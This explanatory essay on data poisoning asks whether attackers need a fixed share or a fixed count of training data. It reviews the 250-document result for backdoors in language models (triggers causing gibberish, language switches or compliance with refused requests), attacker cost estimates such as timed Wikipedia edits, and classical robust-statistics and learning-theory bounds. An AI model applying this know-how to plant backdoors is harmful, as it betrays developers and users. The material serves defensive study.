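# How much training data must an attacker control? From contamination fractions to constant poison counts

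## What does it mean for an attacker to control part of the training data?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a large collection of examples called the training set. For a spam filter, the examples are emails labeled spam or legitimate. For a language model, they are documents, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Anyone who can slip chosen examples into the training set has some influence over the resulting model. Statisticians began studying how much influence a given amount of data can have in the 1960s, and experiments on language models reopened the question in 2025.

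Attackers can control part of the training data because developers collect much of it from sources that anyone can write to. Anthropic describes the source for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as enormous amounts of public text, including personal websites and blog posts. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can change a Wikipedia page, post on Reddit or fill a private website with a billion tokens of any text. Poisoning predates language models. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the poisonings that have happened in practice. Microsoft built Tay to learn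 language from its users, and it learned offensive statements from them.

An example is clean if it comes from the source that the developer meant to sample, and poisoned if the attacker chose it. An attacker who controls part of the training data decides what some of the examples contain, but has no control over the other examples, the training procedure or anything the developer does afterwards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker does not know the model's architecture and cannot choose when the poisoned documents appear in training, because they are placed at random positions. In image classification, some attackers can set both the image and its label, while others can only submit images that somebody else will label correctly. NIST notes that backdoor attacks of the second kind, called "clean-label" attacks, typically need more poisoned examples, so a figure for how much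 data an attacker needs means little without a statement of what the attacker can change.

### What the attacker may want

The crudest aim is to make the model useless to everyone by raising its overall error. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a classifier that draws a line to separate stop signs from speed-limit signs. The attacker adds examples that rotate the line until stop signs fall on the wrong side. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block real messages. This kind of damage raises test error, the error rate on fresh clean examples, so a developer who monitors it will usually notice.

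In a targeted attack, the attacker instead wants the model to get a single input wrong. For example, the attacker may want a scanner to pass one malicious file while still judging every other file correctly. This is easy if the attacker can also set the labels, because inserting several copies of the input with the wrong label will teach the model the wrong answer. Researchers therefore mostly study the clean-label version, in which the attacker can't set the labels.

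A backdoor is behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the attack that introduced the idea in 2017, the attacker put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. In a language model, the trigger can be a rare string of characters, and the behaviour can be a burst of gibberish, a switch from English to German or compliance with a request it would otherwise refuse. A backdoor attacker usually acts twice, first to poison the training set and later to present the trigger. Ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it by accident.

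Some attacks fall between these aims. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to prefer one brand of printer over another, or to make a false claim about geography, for any user who raised the subject, without a trigger. Such attacks affect more than one chosen input but much less than a general failure would.

How much data an attacker needs depends partly on the attacker's aim. According to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), changing a good fraction of all predictions requires substantial changes to the model, whereas targeted attacks require less control over the training set. Enough examples to plant a backdoor may therefore be far too few to raise the general error rate.

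Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants the model to switch to German, and it does so on 270 of 300 English prompts containing the trigger, the rate is 90%. A switch of language is easy to recognise, but judging gibberish requires a threshold. Zhang and colleagues count a response as gibberish if a separate language model gives it a perplexity above 100, which loosely means that the average token had a probability below 1%. Researchers also need to test the model on inputs without the trigger, because a model that always produced gibberish would score 100% but be easy to detect.

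### Fraction and count

Suppose a training set holds *n* clean examples and *k* poisoned ones. The poison count is *k*. The poisoned fraction, usually written ε, is the attacker's share of the whole:

ε = k / (n + k), and therefore k = εn / (1 − ε).

When *n* is fixed, the poison count and the contamination fraction can each be calculated from the other. With 9,900 clean examples, 100 poisoned examples make up 1% of the training data.

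If the clean data grows to 99,900 examples, an attacker who still has 100 poisoned examples controls 0.1% of the training set, a tenth of the earlier share, while an attacker who still controls 1% needs 1,009 of them. An experimenter who moves to the larger training set therefore has to choose whether to keep the number of poisoned examples or their share fixed, and that choice is a substantive assumption about what real attackers can do.

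Let *k\**(*n*) be the smallest number of poisoned examples that achieves a given attack success rate when there are *n* clean examples. If attacks need a fixed fraction of the data, *k\** grows in proportion to *n*. If they need a fixed count, *k\** stays constant and the required fraction falls roughly as 1/*n*. Growth between these two extremes is also possible. If *k\** grew like the square root of *n*, for example, a hundredfold increase in clean data would require ten times as many poisoned examples, but only about a tenth of the original fraction. Larger training sets would then be harder to poison, though far less so than if attacks needed a fixed fraction. "Near-constant count" means that *k\** changes little or not at all as *n* grows.

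A study that uses only one training set size cannot distinguish these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on 100 billion tokens and, in most experiments, let the attacker control 0.1% of them, or 100 million tokens. Their result is equally compatible with the attack's success depending on the fraction or on the count. Distinguishing the two requires varying the amount of clean data while holding either the count or the fraction fixed.

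Documents in a language model's training data differ in length. If the *k* poisoned documents average *a* tokens and the *n* clean ones average *b*, the attacker's share of the tokens is *ka* / (*ka* + *nb*), which equals the share of documents only when *a* = *b*. Anyone reporting a percentage of a text corpus therefore has to specify whether it is a share of documents or of tokens. The number of poisoned documents also leaves out their length, and Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could always make the page bigger.

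### 250 documents in a growing corpus

The current debate began with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple gibberish backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so the corpus ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the 2022 work that recommended it as the best use of a given computing budget.

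The same 420,000 tokens are 0.0035% of the smaller corpus and 0.00016% of the larger one. An attacker who had to control 0.1% of the larger corpus would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length. The table shows the same calculation for all four model sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Corpus (tokens) | Share held by 250 documents | Tokens needed to hold 0.1% | Documents needed to hold 0.1% |
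|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 12 million | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 40 million | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 million | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 260 million | about 155,000 |

At the largest size, the two attackers differ by a factor of more than 600, and the gap widens as the corpus grows. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, or nearly 600,000 documents. Older conventions seem even odder at this scale. Cinà and colleagues, whose survey deals mainly with image classifiers, call anything up to 10% of the training set "small", but 10% of 260 billion tokens would be about 15 million of these documents.

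### Why the choice of measure matters

An attacker's effort depends on how many items they must plant, because each fake account, web page or edit takes work, and platforms that moderate their content make it harder. *Mithridates*, a 2023 study of how exposed training pipelines are to backdoors, treats the attacker's costs as roughly proportional to the size of the compromised part of the data. If the attacker must control a fixed fraction of the data, growth therefore protects the developer. Going from 12 to 260 billion tokens makes the attack more than 20 times as expensive, and commercial pressure already encourages that growth. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, growth doesn't raise the cost. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks even become easier, because a larger corpus draws on more places where somebody could plant the same few documents. According to the survey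 *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report treated the 250-document result as undermining the intuition that larger datasets dilute poison.

The same survey cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost about $60. The dataset consists of web links to about 400 million images, with captions, and an attacker could poison it by changing what some of those links lead to. Although 0.01% is a small share, it amounts to around 40,000 images.

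An attacker might be able to control 0.1% of a large corpus. Zhang and colleagues defend that budget as practical, citing a conservative estimate that a well-timed attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the regular snapshots that end up in training data. Souly and colleagues estimate that this equals about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. But Wikipedia is limited in size, so if a corpus grew tenfold and included no more of Wikipedia, that 0.27% would become 0.027%. The share an attacker can control today is therefore a poor guide to the share they could control later, unless developers increase the weight of the vulnerable source as they scale.

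Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 experiments, doubts that the difference helps attackers as much as it might seem. It thinks attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any data they control into a training set, and only secondarily by the exact number of examples. That is a fair point about attackers who have no way to insert data, but it applies less to someone who already has one and wants to know whether 250 documents are enough or 155,000 are needed.

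Both measures remain in use. In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still defined the attacker's limit as a share of the corpus, at most 0.1% of its tokens. Classical theory has long used this measure. It ties the harm that corrupted data can do to ε, and limits that harm more tightly as ε shrinks. This is why the 2018 study of sanitization defences could treat it as a puzzle how an attacker with 1% of the training data might raise test error by 10 percentage points. But 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor in corpora of both 12 billion and 260 billion tokens, although the theory suggests that their effect should be negligible, especially in the larger corpus. Either the theory fails for large language models, or the harm that it limits is a different quantity from the success that the experiments measured.

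## How did statisticians come to measure corruption as a fraction?

Statisticians first studied corruption in the form of mistakes, which increase in number with the amount of data. A clerk who miscopies one figure in twenty makes ten times as many errors in ten times as much data, so it is natural to measure the clerk's errors as a share of all the figures. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected such shares for what statisticians call gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points and copying errors. A spot check of medical data in one clinic had found 8–12%, and routine readings of earthquake records contained 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. Hampel thought 5–10% was normal.

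A very small share of contaminated data can change which statistical method works better. In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey mixed readings from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a small share from a second one, which had the same centre and three times the spread. He then compared the standard deviation, which measures spread using each reading's squared distance from the average, with the mean deviation, which uses the distance itself. On purely normal data the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient, so it needs about 14% more data to be equally precise. With a little of the wider distribution mixed in, it becomes the better of the two. Stigler (2010) puts the threshold at 0.8% of the data, but Hampel gives 0.18%, as corrected by Peter Huber, and the large-sample formulas support the lower figure. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean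 Difference*, write that the result surprised most statisticians at the time.

### Huber's contamination model

Tukey had picked one particular kind of bad data. In 1964 Huber, a Swiss statistician, allowed any kind. In his contamination model each reading comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution, ε is a fixed share and Q is any distribution whatever. A reading is good with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it can be anything. Huber wanted the estimator with the best worst case. One can think of it as a game in which the statistician chooses a method for turning readings into an estimate, and an opponent who knows the method then chooses the Q that does it the most harm.

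Suppose a laboratory weighs a 50-gram object many times on a scale whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and 5% of the readings are corrupt. If every corrupt reading is 150 grams, the mean is 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 150 = 55 grams. If every corrupt reading is 1,050 grams, the mean is 100 grams, and an opponent who chooses the corrupt readings can move the mean to any value.

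The median, the middle reading, hardly moves. The opponent's best choice is to put all the corrupt readings on one side, say above. Half of all readings then lie below the median, and all of these are clean. They make up 50/95, or 52.6%, of the clean readings, so the median moves from the 50th percentile of the clean distribution to the 52.6th. For a normal distribution that is a shift of 0.066 standard deviations, which gives an estimate of 50.07 grams, however large the corrupt readings are.

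For any ε below one half, the largest shift is Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentile of the normal distribution into a distance from its centre. Loh (2025) derives this formula in *Short course on robust statistics* and proves that, among estimators that move with the data when every reading shifts by the same amount, no other has a smaller worst case.

The median wastes information because it ignores how far away the other readings are. Huber therefore also looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance, this time requiring Q to be symmetric around the true value so that bias would not arise. The result, now called the Huber estimator, treats readings close to the estimate as the mean does, but caps the influence of any reading more than *k* standard deviations away. For ε = 5%, the best *k* is about 1.4. The worst-case variance is then 1.26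 times the mean's variance on clean data, compared with 1.74 times for the median and no upper limit for the mean. On perfectly clean data, the Huber estimator's variance is about 5% higher than the mean's.

Tukey wrote in 1960 that "The problem is a large sample problem" (quoted in Huber, 2002, *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*). One reason is that collecting more data at the same rate of corruption reduces the random error but not the shift that corruption causes. With 1,000 readings from the scale, chance alone moves the median by about 0.04 grams, so a shift of 0.066 is easy to miss. With a million readings, the random error falls to 0.00125 grams, and the shift is more than fifty times as large.

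If the number of corrupt readings stays at 50 while the total grows to a million, they can shift the median by at most 0.00006 grams, about a twentieth of the random error. To shift it by as much as the random error, the opponent needs about √*n* corrupt readings out of *n*, which is 32 in a thousand and 1,000 in a million. Even this modest aim requires more corrupt readings as the data grow, though their number rises far more slowly than the total.

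### The breakdown point

Corrupting 5% of a dataset does its median little harm, but corrupting some larger share must ruin it. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, named this limit the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.

Hampel's definition describes what happens as samples grow without limit. He preferred it that way, and in Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, he explains that he never felt the need for a general finite-sample definition. Others did. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the simplified version for finite samples to David Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983. It starts from an actual data set of *n* points and works by counting:

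ε\* = (1/*n*) × the smallest *m* such that replacing *m* of the *n* points can move the estimate without limit.

Dividing by *n* turns the count into a fraction. Loh uses a slightly different convention, the largest *m* that does no such damage, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 0 instead of 1/*n*.

Hampel reanalysed ten numbers that textbooks had long used as an example of normally distributed data, the differences in extra sleep that patients got from two drugs. Nine of them lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58 and the median 1.30, and without the 4.6 the mean drops to 1.24. If someone had misplaced the decimal point and written 46, the mean would have been 5.72 and the median still 1.30. A single false value can ruin the mean of ten numbers or of ten million, although it has to be more extreme in the larger set. The median fails only when at least half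 the numbers are false, whatever the size of the set.

In the notation of the previous section, *k\**(*n*) is 1 for the mean at every *n*, and about *n*/2 for the median. The trimmed mean, which discards a chosen share of the readings at each end and averages the rest, falls between them. If it discards 10% at each end, it can tolerate 100 false readings in a thousand, or 100,000 in a million, even if they all lie on the same side. Huber's estimator does better. In *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, Huber (1984) proved that a class of estimators that includes it has a breakdown point of one half, the same as the median.

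The amount of bad data needed to corrupt a result therefore depends on the procedure. A constant number of bad points is enough if the procedure is not robust, while a robust procedure can tolerate a constant fraction of them. Ordinary training of a machine-learning model minimises the average loss over individual examples, which makes it more like the mean than the median, and there was never a general reason to expect it to tolerate any particular share of bad data.

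One point can ruin the mean, however, only because the opponent can make it as extreme as they like. If the scale reads only from 0 to 100 grams, replacing one reading among *n* moves the mean by at most 100/*n* grams, and replacing a share ε of them moves it by at most 100ε. The mean then behaves much as the median does under light contamination, and a fixed number of replaced readings moves it less and less as the data grow. Whether a fixed number of points is enough therefore depends on how much influence a single point can have.

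The breakdown point is also a crude measure, because it only marks the level of contamination at which an estimate becomes worthless. With 40% contamination the median has not broken down, but it may be off by nearly a full standard deviation. Huber thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as using a procedure with one below 5%. Sometimes robustness is the wrong goal. Hampel gives the example of average income, where the few very large values are genuine and an estimator that discounted them would measure something other than the average.

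### An opponent who sees the sample

In Huber's model the opponent chooses the contaminating distribution Q in advance, and chance decides which readings come from it. With 1,000 readings and ε = 5%, the expected number of corrupt readings is 50, with a standard deviation of about seven. A stronger opponent sees the finished sample, then chooses which points to change and what to replace them with. The finite-sample breakdown point allows for such an opponent because it takes the worst case over every way of altering the data.

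Replacing points also does more damage than adding them. Adding high readings leaves all the clean ones in place, while replacing low readings with high ones also reduces the number of low readings. If an opponent replaces 5% of the readings this way, the median moves to the 55th percentile of the clean data, a shift of 0.126 standard deviations, compared with 0.066 for Huber's opponent. The table gives the largest shift in the median, in standard deviations, for a large sample of normal data.

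| Corrupt share | Opponent chooses Q in advance | Opponent sees the sample and replaces points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 50% | no limit | no limit |

The stronger opponent does about twice the damage at small shares, but for both, the share of the data they corrupt determines the outcome. Statisticians had noticed something similar in different terms. Huber reports that Tukey first studied "robustness", meaning insensitivity to small changes in the population the data come from, and later preferred "resistance", meaning insensitivity to small changes in the sample itself. A theorem of Hampel's makes the two equivalent for most practical purposes.

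A poisoner who puts up new web pages adds data, usually without having seen the rest of the corpus, while one who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot replaces existing data. Learning theory has its own versions of these two attackers, called malicious noise and nasty noise respectively.

### Many dimensions

Methods that work for a single number, such as a weight, do not carry over easily to a model with many parameters. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this as a trade-off between robustness and ease of computation. Tukey's generalisation of the median to many dimensions, for example, is robust but hard to compute.

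The obvious shortcuts fail in high dimensions. Taking the median of each coordinate is fast, but with 10,000 coordinates and 5% contamination, each median can be off by 0.066 standard deviations, which adds up to a distance of 0.066 × √10,000 = 6.6. Throwing out suspicious points and averaging the rest also fails. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that various estimators of this type have a breakdown point of at most 1/(*d* + 1) in *d* dimensions, which is 0.1% when *d* is 999.

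Bad points are hard to spot in many dimensions because clean points are already far from the centre. Suppose the clean data are normal in 10,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A typical clean point lies about 100 from the centre. Suppose also that 5% of the points come from a copy of the same cloud, shifted by 0.1 in every coordinate, which is a total distance of 10. A typical bad point then lies about 100.5 from the centre, well within the normal range, so checking distances will not detect it. Together, though, the bad points shift the mean by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

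In 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas and his co-authors found a way around this in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. One of their methods looks for the extra variance that such points create. In the example, the variance along the line between the two clouds is 5.75 when it should be 1. The algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is too large, it removes or down-weights the points that lie furthest out in that direction, then repeats until the variance is not too large in any direction.

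Limiting the variance in every direction also limits how far the bad points can move the mean. To move the mean by δ in some direction, a share ε of the points must lie about δ/ε away in that direction on average, which adds roughly δ²/ε to the variance there. If the extra variance is at most λ in every direction when the algorithm stops, the remaining bad points can have moved the mean by no more than about √(ελ). With ε = 5% and λ = 1, that is 0.22 standard deviations. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, though the algorithm needs more data as the dimension rises to estimate the variance reliably in every direction.

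Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant then studied the case where most of the data are bad. No method can return one reliable answer in this case, because the bad points can look like a clean data set with a different mean. Their algorithm instead returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. The length of the list still depends on a fraction, now the clean share of the data, and the list gets longer as that share shrinks.

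## How much malicious noise can a learner tolerate?

A spam filter must learn a rule for sorting messages it has never seen, which takes more than estimating a quantity such as a mean. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined success at this kind of task, and his definition is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) introduces it with a child who learns to recognise dogs from a picture book while an adult says which pictures show one. The learner knows a class of candidate rules, and one of these, the target, labels every example correctly. From a random sample of labelled examples, the learner must produce its own rule, called a hypothesis. A hypothesis is approximately correct if it mislabels a fresh example with probability at most ε, and the learner succeeds if it produces such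 a hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ. It needs the allowance ε because rare kinds of example may be missing from the sample, and δ because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance. The learner must succeed whatever distribution the examples come from, but the fresh examples come from the same distribution as the sample.

In this literature ε therefore stands for an error rate. The corrupted share of the data, which robust statistics calls ε, is usually η.

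Valiant's first definition assumes that every example is genuine. *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) dropped that assumption and introduced malicious noise. Each example the learner requests is genuine with probability 1 − η, and with probability η an adversary chooses both its input and its label. The adversary knows the target, the distribution and the current state of the learner's computation, and has unlimited computing power. The resulting data resemble Huber's mixture, except that the adversary can adapt each bad example to what the learner has already seen. Valiant suspected that learning was feasible only at very low rates of malicious noise.

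### Two rules the learner cannot tell apart

In 1988, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. In their conference paper, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors (Extended Abstract)*, and the full 1993 version, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, the learner has separate sources of positive and negative examples. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) simplifies the proof to a single source and two inputs, *u* and *v*.

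Suppose the class contains two rules that agree on *u* and disagree on *v*. For a spam filter, *u* might be a newsletter that both rules accept, and *v* an invoice that one rule accepts and the other rejects as spam. Suppose a share ε of genuine messages are invoices and the rest are newsletters. A filter that gets invoices wrong then has an error of ε, which is too high if the error must be below ε.

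At every opportunity, the adversary sends an invoice with the wrong label. The learner then receives:

- a newsletter with the right label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε);
- an invoice with the right label, with probability (1 − η)ε;
- an invoice with the wrong label, with probability η.

Right and wrong labels on invoices are equally common when η = (1 − η)ε, or η = ε/(1 + ε). At that rate, half the invoices are labeled "spam" and half "legitimate", whichever rule is true. The data therefore has the same distribution under both rules, and no amount of data or computing power can show which one is true.

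Let *q* be the probability that the learner ends up with a filter that accepts invoices. Then *q* must be at least 1 − δ if the first rule is the target, and at most δ if the second is. But *q* depends only on the data, so it is the same in both cases. It cannot meet both conditions for any δ below one half, so the learner can do no better than guess.

With ε = 5%, the threshold is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. At that noise rate, a sample of 21,000 messages would contain, on average, 19,000 newsletters, 1,000 invoices with the right label and 1,000 from the adversary with the wrong one. An adversary who chooses 10% of the messages can produce the same confusion by making 52% of them genuine. As a rule of thumb, Kearns and Li suggest that 90% accuracy requires keeping the noise below about 10%.

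### Matching the clean data

The adversary succeeds by sending as many invoices as the clean data contain. If the disputed inputs make up a share *p* of the *n* clean examples, the adversary needs about *pn* bad ones, which is 1,000 for 20,000 clean messages and a million for 20 million. If the adversary sent only 1,000 in the larger case, clean invoices would outnumber bad ones by a thousand to one. Those 1,000 messages could create a dispute over inputs that make up at most 0.005% of the clean data, so the error would also be at most 0.005%.

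This requirement is why the theorem states its bound as a fraction of the data, and why the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows in proportion to the clean data. It mostly doesn't apply to a backdoor attacker, because clean data contain almost no inputs with the trigger. The theorems do not cover backdoor attacks because they measure error on the clean distribution.

The proof also assumes a distribution that favors the adversary. If any two rules in the class disagreed on at least 30% of the messages, the adversary would need to control 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of the data to make two rules indistinguishable to the learner. The threshold of ε/(1 + ε) therefore limits what a learner can guarantee without assumptions about the distribution. It does not predict how much damage a given amount of noise will do on a particular dataset.

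Learners can tolerate far more noise if nobody chooses where it falls. In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied labels that flip at random with probability η. A rule with true error *R* disagrees with a noisy example with probability η + (1 − 2η)*R*. At 30% noise, the target rule disagrees with 30% of the examples, and a rule with 5% error disagrees with 32%. The better rule still has fewer disagreements, so a learner with enough data can find it. The bound that Diochnos gives implies that, at this noise level, about 87,500 examples are enough to choose a rule from a million candidates with 95% confidence that its error is below 5%.

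An adversary who can change labels but not inputs gains little over random flips. Diochnos shows that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples takes no more data against this adversary than under random noise. In the invoice example, the adversary could alter only about 30% of the invoices, and the other 70% would keep their correct labels. Malicious noise does so much more harm because the adversary can turn a newsletter into an invoice, and so concentrate all the bad examples on the one kind of message that matters.

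An adversary may need to match far fewer examples if the learner sees only one kind of label. Kearns and Li considered a learner that sees only accepted inputs and must learn a checklist rule, which accepts an input only if it has every feature on the list. The target rule accepts all but one of a set of inputs, and the accepted ones have equal probabilities that sum to ε. The adversary presents the remaining input exactly as often as each of the others, so the learner cannot tell which one the target rejects. A rule that accepts that input may misclassify every input that should be rejected. With *m* features to check, this learner can tolerate noise only below ε/(*m* − 1). For 101 features and an allowed error ε of 5%, that is 0.05% of the data. Because this limit is still a fraction of the data, the adversary needs more examples as the clean data grow.

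### The error floor

Solving η = ε/(1 + ε) for ε gives the smallest error a learner can guarantee at noise rate η, which is η/(1 − η). With *k* bad examples and *n* clean ones, η is *k*/(*n* + *k*), so this minimum is *k*/*n*. For 100 bad examples and 9,900 clean ones, it is about 1.01%.

Given enough data, a learner can get arbitrarily close to this floor by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The target disagrees with none of the clean examples, so it disagrees with at most *k* examples, and so does the chosen rule. Even if all of the chosen rule's disagreements are with clean examples, its error on the clean examples is at most *k*/*n*. In a large sample, this error is close to its error on fresh clean examples.

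A learner needs a lot of data to get close to the lowest achievable error. In *Sample-Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999) use Δ for how far the noise rate is below the threshold. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements takes on the order of *d*ε/Δ² examples. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Halving the gap quadruples the data required. Other strategies need fewer examples, but no sample is large enough once the noise rate reaches the threshold.

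### Why there are two thresholds

Some papers put the threshold at ε/(1 + ε), which applies to deterministic hypotheses, and others at 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which applies when the hypothesis may be randomized. If the training data leave it unclear whether invoices are spam, a randomized filter can toss a fair coin for each one. It then gets half of them wrong on average whichever rule is true, so its error is ε/2, and controlling 4.8% of the training data is no longer enough to defeat it. To force an error of ε, the adversary has to make the correct labels unclear for a share 2ε of the clean data. Replacing ε with 2ε in the original formula gives 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 9.1% for ε = 5%.

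A biased coin would do no better. A filter that accepts invoices with probability *r* misclassifies a fraction 1 − *r* of them under one rule and *r* under the other, and the larger fraction is always at least half. The lower bound on error for randomised hypotheses is therefore half the earlier one, ½ × η/(1 − η).

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues pointed out that the old threshold fails for randomised hypotheses. Kearns and Li had remarked that all their results would still hold for such hypotheses, but the invoice filter is a counterexample to their threshold result. Diochnos considers only hypotheses that always give the same label to the same input, so the old threshold is correct in that setting.

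Another difference in convention affects only the boundary. Kearns and Li, like Diochnos, require an error strictly below ε, so the adversary wins at exactly ε/(1 + ε). Servedio allows an error of exactly ε, so the adversary must make the disputed share slightly larger. Kearns and Li also require the error to be below ε on positive and negative examples separately, whereas Diochnos uses a single overall error, but the threshold is the same.

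For 27 years nobody knew how to reach the lower floor with a reasonable amount of data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could approach it with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample of practical size, they could get the error down only to 6/7 of the deterministic floor, and their method required solving a hard combinatorial problem. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives an algorithm that approaches the lower floor with a practical sample. To get within *a* of that floor, it needs a number of examples proportional to *d*/*a*².

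The learner does not know which examples are bad, but every candidate rule implies an answer, because if that rule is the target, the adversary must have supplied all the examples that contradict it. Blanc's algorithm looks for one randomised hypothesis that does well on the remaining examples for every rule that could plausibly be the target. It proceeds as follows:

1. Keep a weighted mixture of rules, starting with any one of them.
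2. Turn the mixture's vote on each input into a probability somewhat more decisive than the vote. If 60% of the weight is on rules that label a message spam, the hypothesis labels it spam with a probability between 67% and 75%.
3. Find the rule against which this hypothesis does worst, and move some weight to it.
4. Repeat until the hypothesis does well enough against every rule.

When the two rules about invoices have equal weight, the hypothesis tosses a fair coin. Finding the worst rule means finding the rule with the fewest disagreements, with some examples counting more than others, so any program that can do one can do the other. The number of repetitions is proportional to 1/*a*.

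Blanc also found that a learner often doesn't need to toss a coin for each prediction. The deterministic floor depends on a single input, the invoice, making up a sizeable share of the data. If there were many different invoices and none was common, the learner could toss a coin once for each possible invoice in advance, and the resulting deterministic filter would get about half of them right. When an input does recur often, Blanc sees little reason for a practical learner not to memorise its label, though that doesn't help if the adversary has made the labels contradictory.

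### Nasty noise

Under malicious noise, chance decides which examples the adversary may change. Kearns and Li noted that their results would also hold against an adversary free to alter any fixed share of the sample. In 2002 Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz studied such an adversary in a model called nasty noise. Like the stronger adversary in robust statistics, it sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace and with what. The number of examples it corrupts is random, with the same distribution as if each example were corrupted independently with probability η.

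The nasty adversary roughly doubles the deterministic floor, from η/(1 − η) to 2η. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 messages in a sample are invoices, and the nasty adversary changes the labels on 1,000 of them, which is 5% of the sample. Half the invoices now have each label, and a filter that picks the wrong label misclassifies every invoice, for an error of 10%. A malicious adversary with the same 5% can make the labels ambiguous for only 5.3% of the clean data because, as with the median, adding bad examples does less damage than replacing good ones.

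Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements can still get arbitrarily close to the floor. The target rule disagrees with at most a fraction η of the corrupted sample, so the chosen rule does too. The corrupted and clean samples differ in at most a fraction η of their examples, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most 2η of the clean sample.

For randomised hypotheses, Blanc proved that the floor is 1.5η if the learner must work for every distribution and η if it knows the distribution of inputs. A learner that knows the distribution can detect when some kind of message is more common than it should be and count the excess as evidence of tampering. A sample of trusted, unlabeled inputs can replace a complete description of the distribution, although it must be somewhat larger than the labeled sample. The table compares the floors, leaving out a small additional term that depends on the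 sample size.

| Noise | Hypothesis | Lowest error at noise rate η | Lowest error at η = 5% | Noise rate at which 5% error is the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | deterministic | η/(1 − η) | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Malicious | randomised | ½ × η/(1 − η) | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Nasty | deterministic | 2η | 10% | 2.5% |
| Nasty | randomised, distribution unknown | 1.5η | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Nasty | randomised, distribution known | η | 5% | 5% |

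### Learners with limited time

All these floors are proportional to η, or nearly so, and a learner with unlimited computing time can reach them. A practical learner, whose time is limited, may tolerate only a noise rate well below the theoretical threshold. For the checklist rules, Kearns and Li showed that an efficient learner that outputs such a rule and tolerates close to the highest possible noise rate would also yield a better approximation method for the classic set cover problem than the simple greedy method, which was then the best known.

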